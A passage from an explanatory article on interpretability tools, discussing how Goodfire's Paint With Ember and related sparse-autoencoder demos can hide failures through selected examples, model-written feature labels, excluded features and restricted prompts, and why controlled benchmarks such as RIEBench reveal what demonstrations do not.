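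The concepts also show that a single feature may not capture a whole object. Goodfire found features for cat eyes, close-ups of cat faces, the surrounding fur and other details, but none for a complete cat's head. Painting with a mixture of these produced a cat's head, but painting with only the strongest feature in the mixture produced an odd creature. Similarly, in the tests on labelled photographs, small groups of features matched people's concepts better than single features did.

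### What visitors don't see

The makers of a tool usually choose which examples visitors see first. Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked the cells that distinguish fireboats from streetcars, though visitors can explore the rest of the atlas. Goodfire's page opens with successful edits and links to a few selected features. Visitors can see from such examples that an edit can work, but not how often it does.

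Labels affect what visitors notice, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the labels for Goodfire's features after looking at three generated pictures of each. Goodfire warns that the pictures and labels for position features are often "uninterpretable or misleading", because a picture can't easily show the idea of a corner. NMF also tended to turn position features into separate concepts that appeared as stripes along the borders, so Goodfire excludes those features when computing the concepts. Excluding them improves the painting tool but hides some of the SAE's features from visitors.

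Design choices can also hide failures. Earlier versions of Paint With Ember accepted any prompt, but prompts sometimes conflicted with the painted concepts, which produced confusing results. After testing the tool with users, Goodfire limited the prompt in the public version to style. Visitors therefore don't see how the painted features behave with other kinds of prompts. This matters because some features in FLUX.1 changed the picture only when the prompt was already related to them.

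Controlled tests give information that a demonstration can't. In the blind-labelled experiments on white stop signs and similar objects, more than a third of the pictures had the requested colour even without any intervention. Someone who tried the intervention once and got a white stop sign might not realise that this could have happened anyway.

The EPFL application's sliders and brushes let visitors try out features, while RIEBench, a benchmark from the same project, measures the features' effects on a fixed set of edits. A visitor might notice that an object moves instead of disappearing, but the benchmark was needed to show that this happens often.

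Hosted tools can also disappear. According to a February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company has deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. The notice is on a page for a language-model tool and doesn't mention Paint With Ember, so it's unclear whether the painting tool still works. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, also describes the demos in a 2025 talk about Goodfire's Ember platform as historical interfaces. Goodfire released the SAE behind Paint With Ember separately, so researchers can test its features without the canvas.
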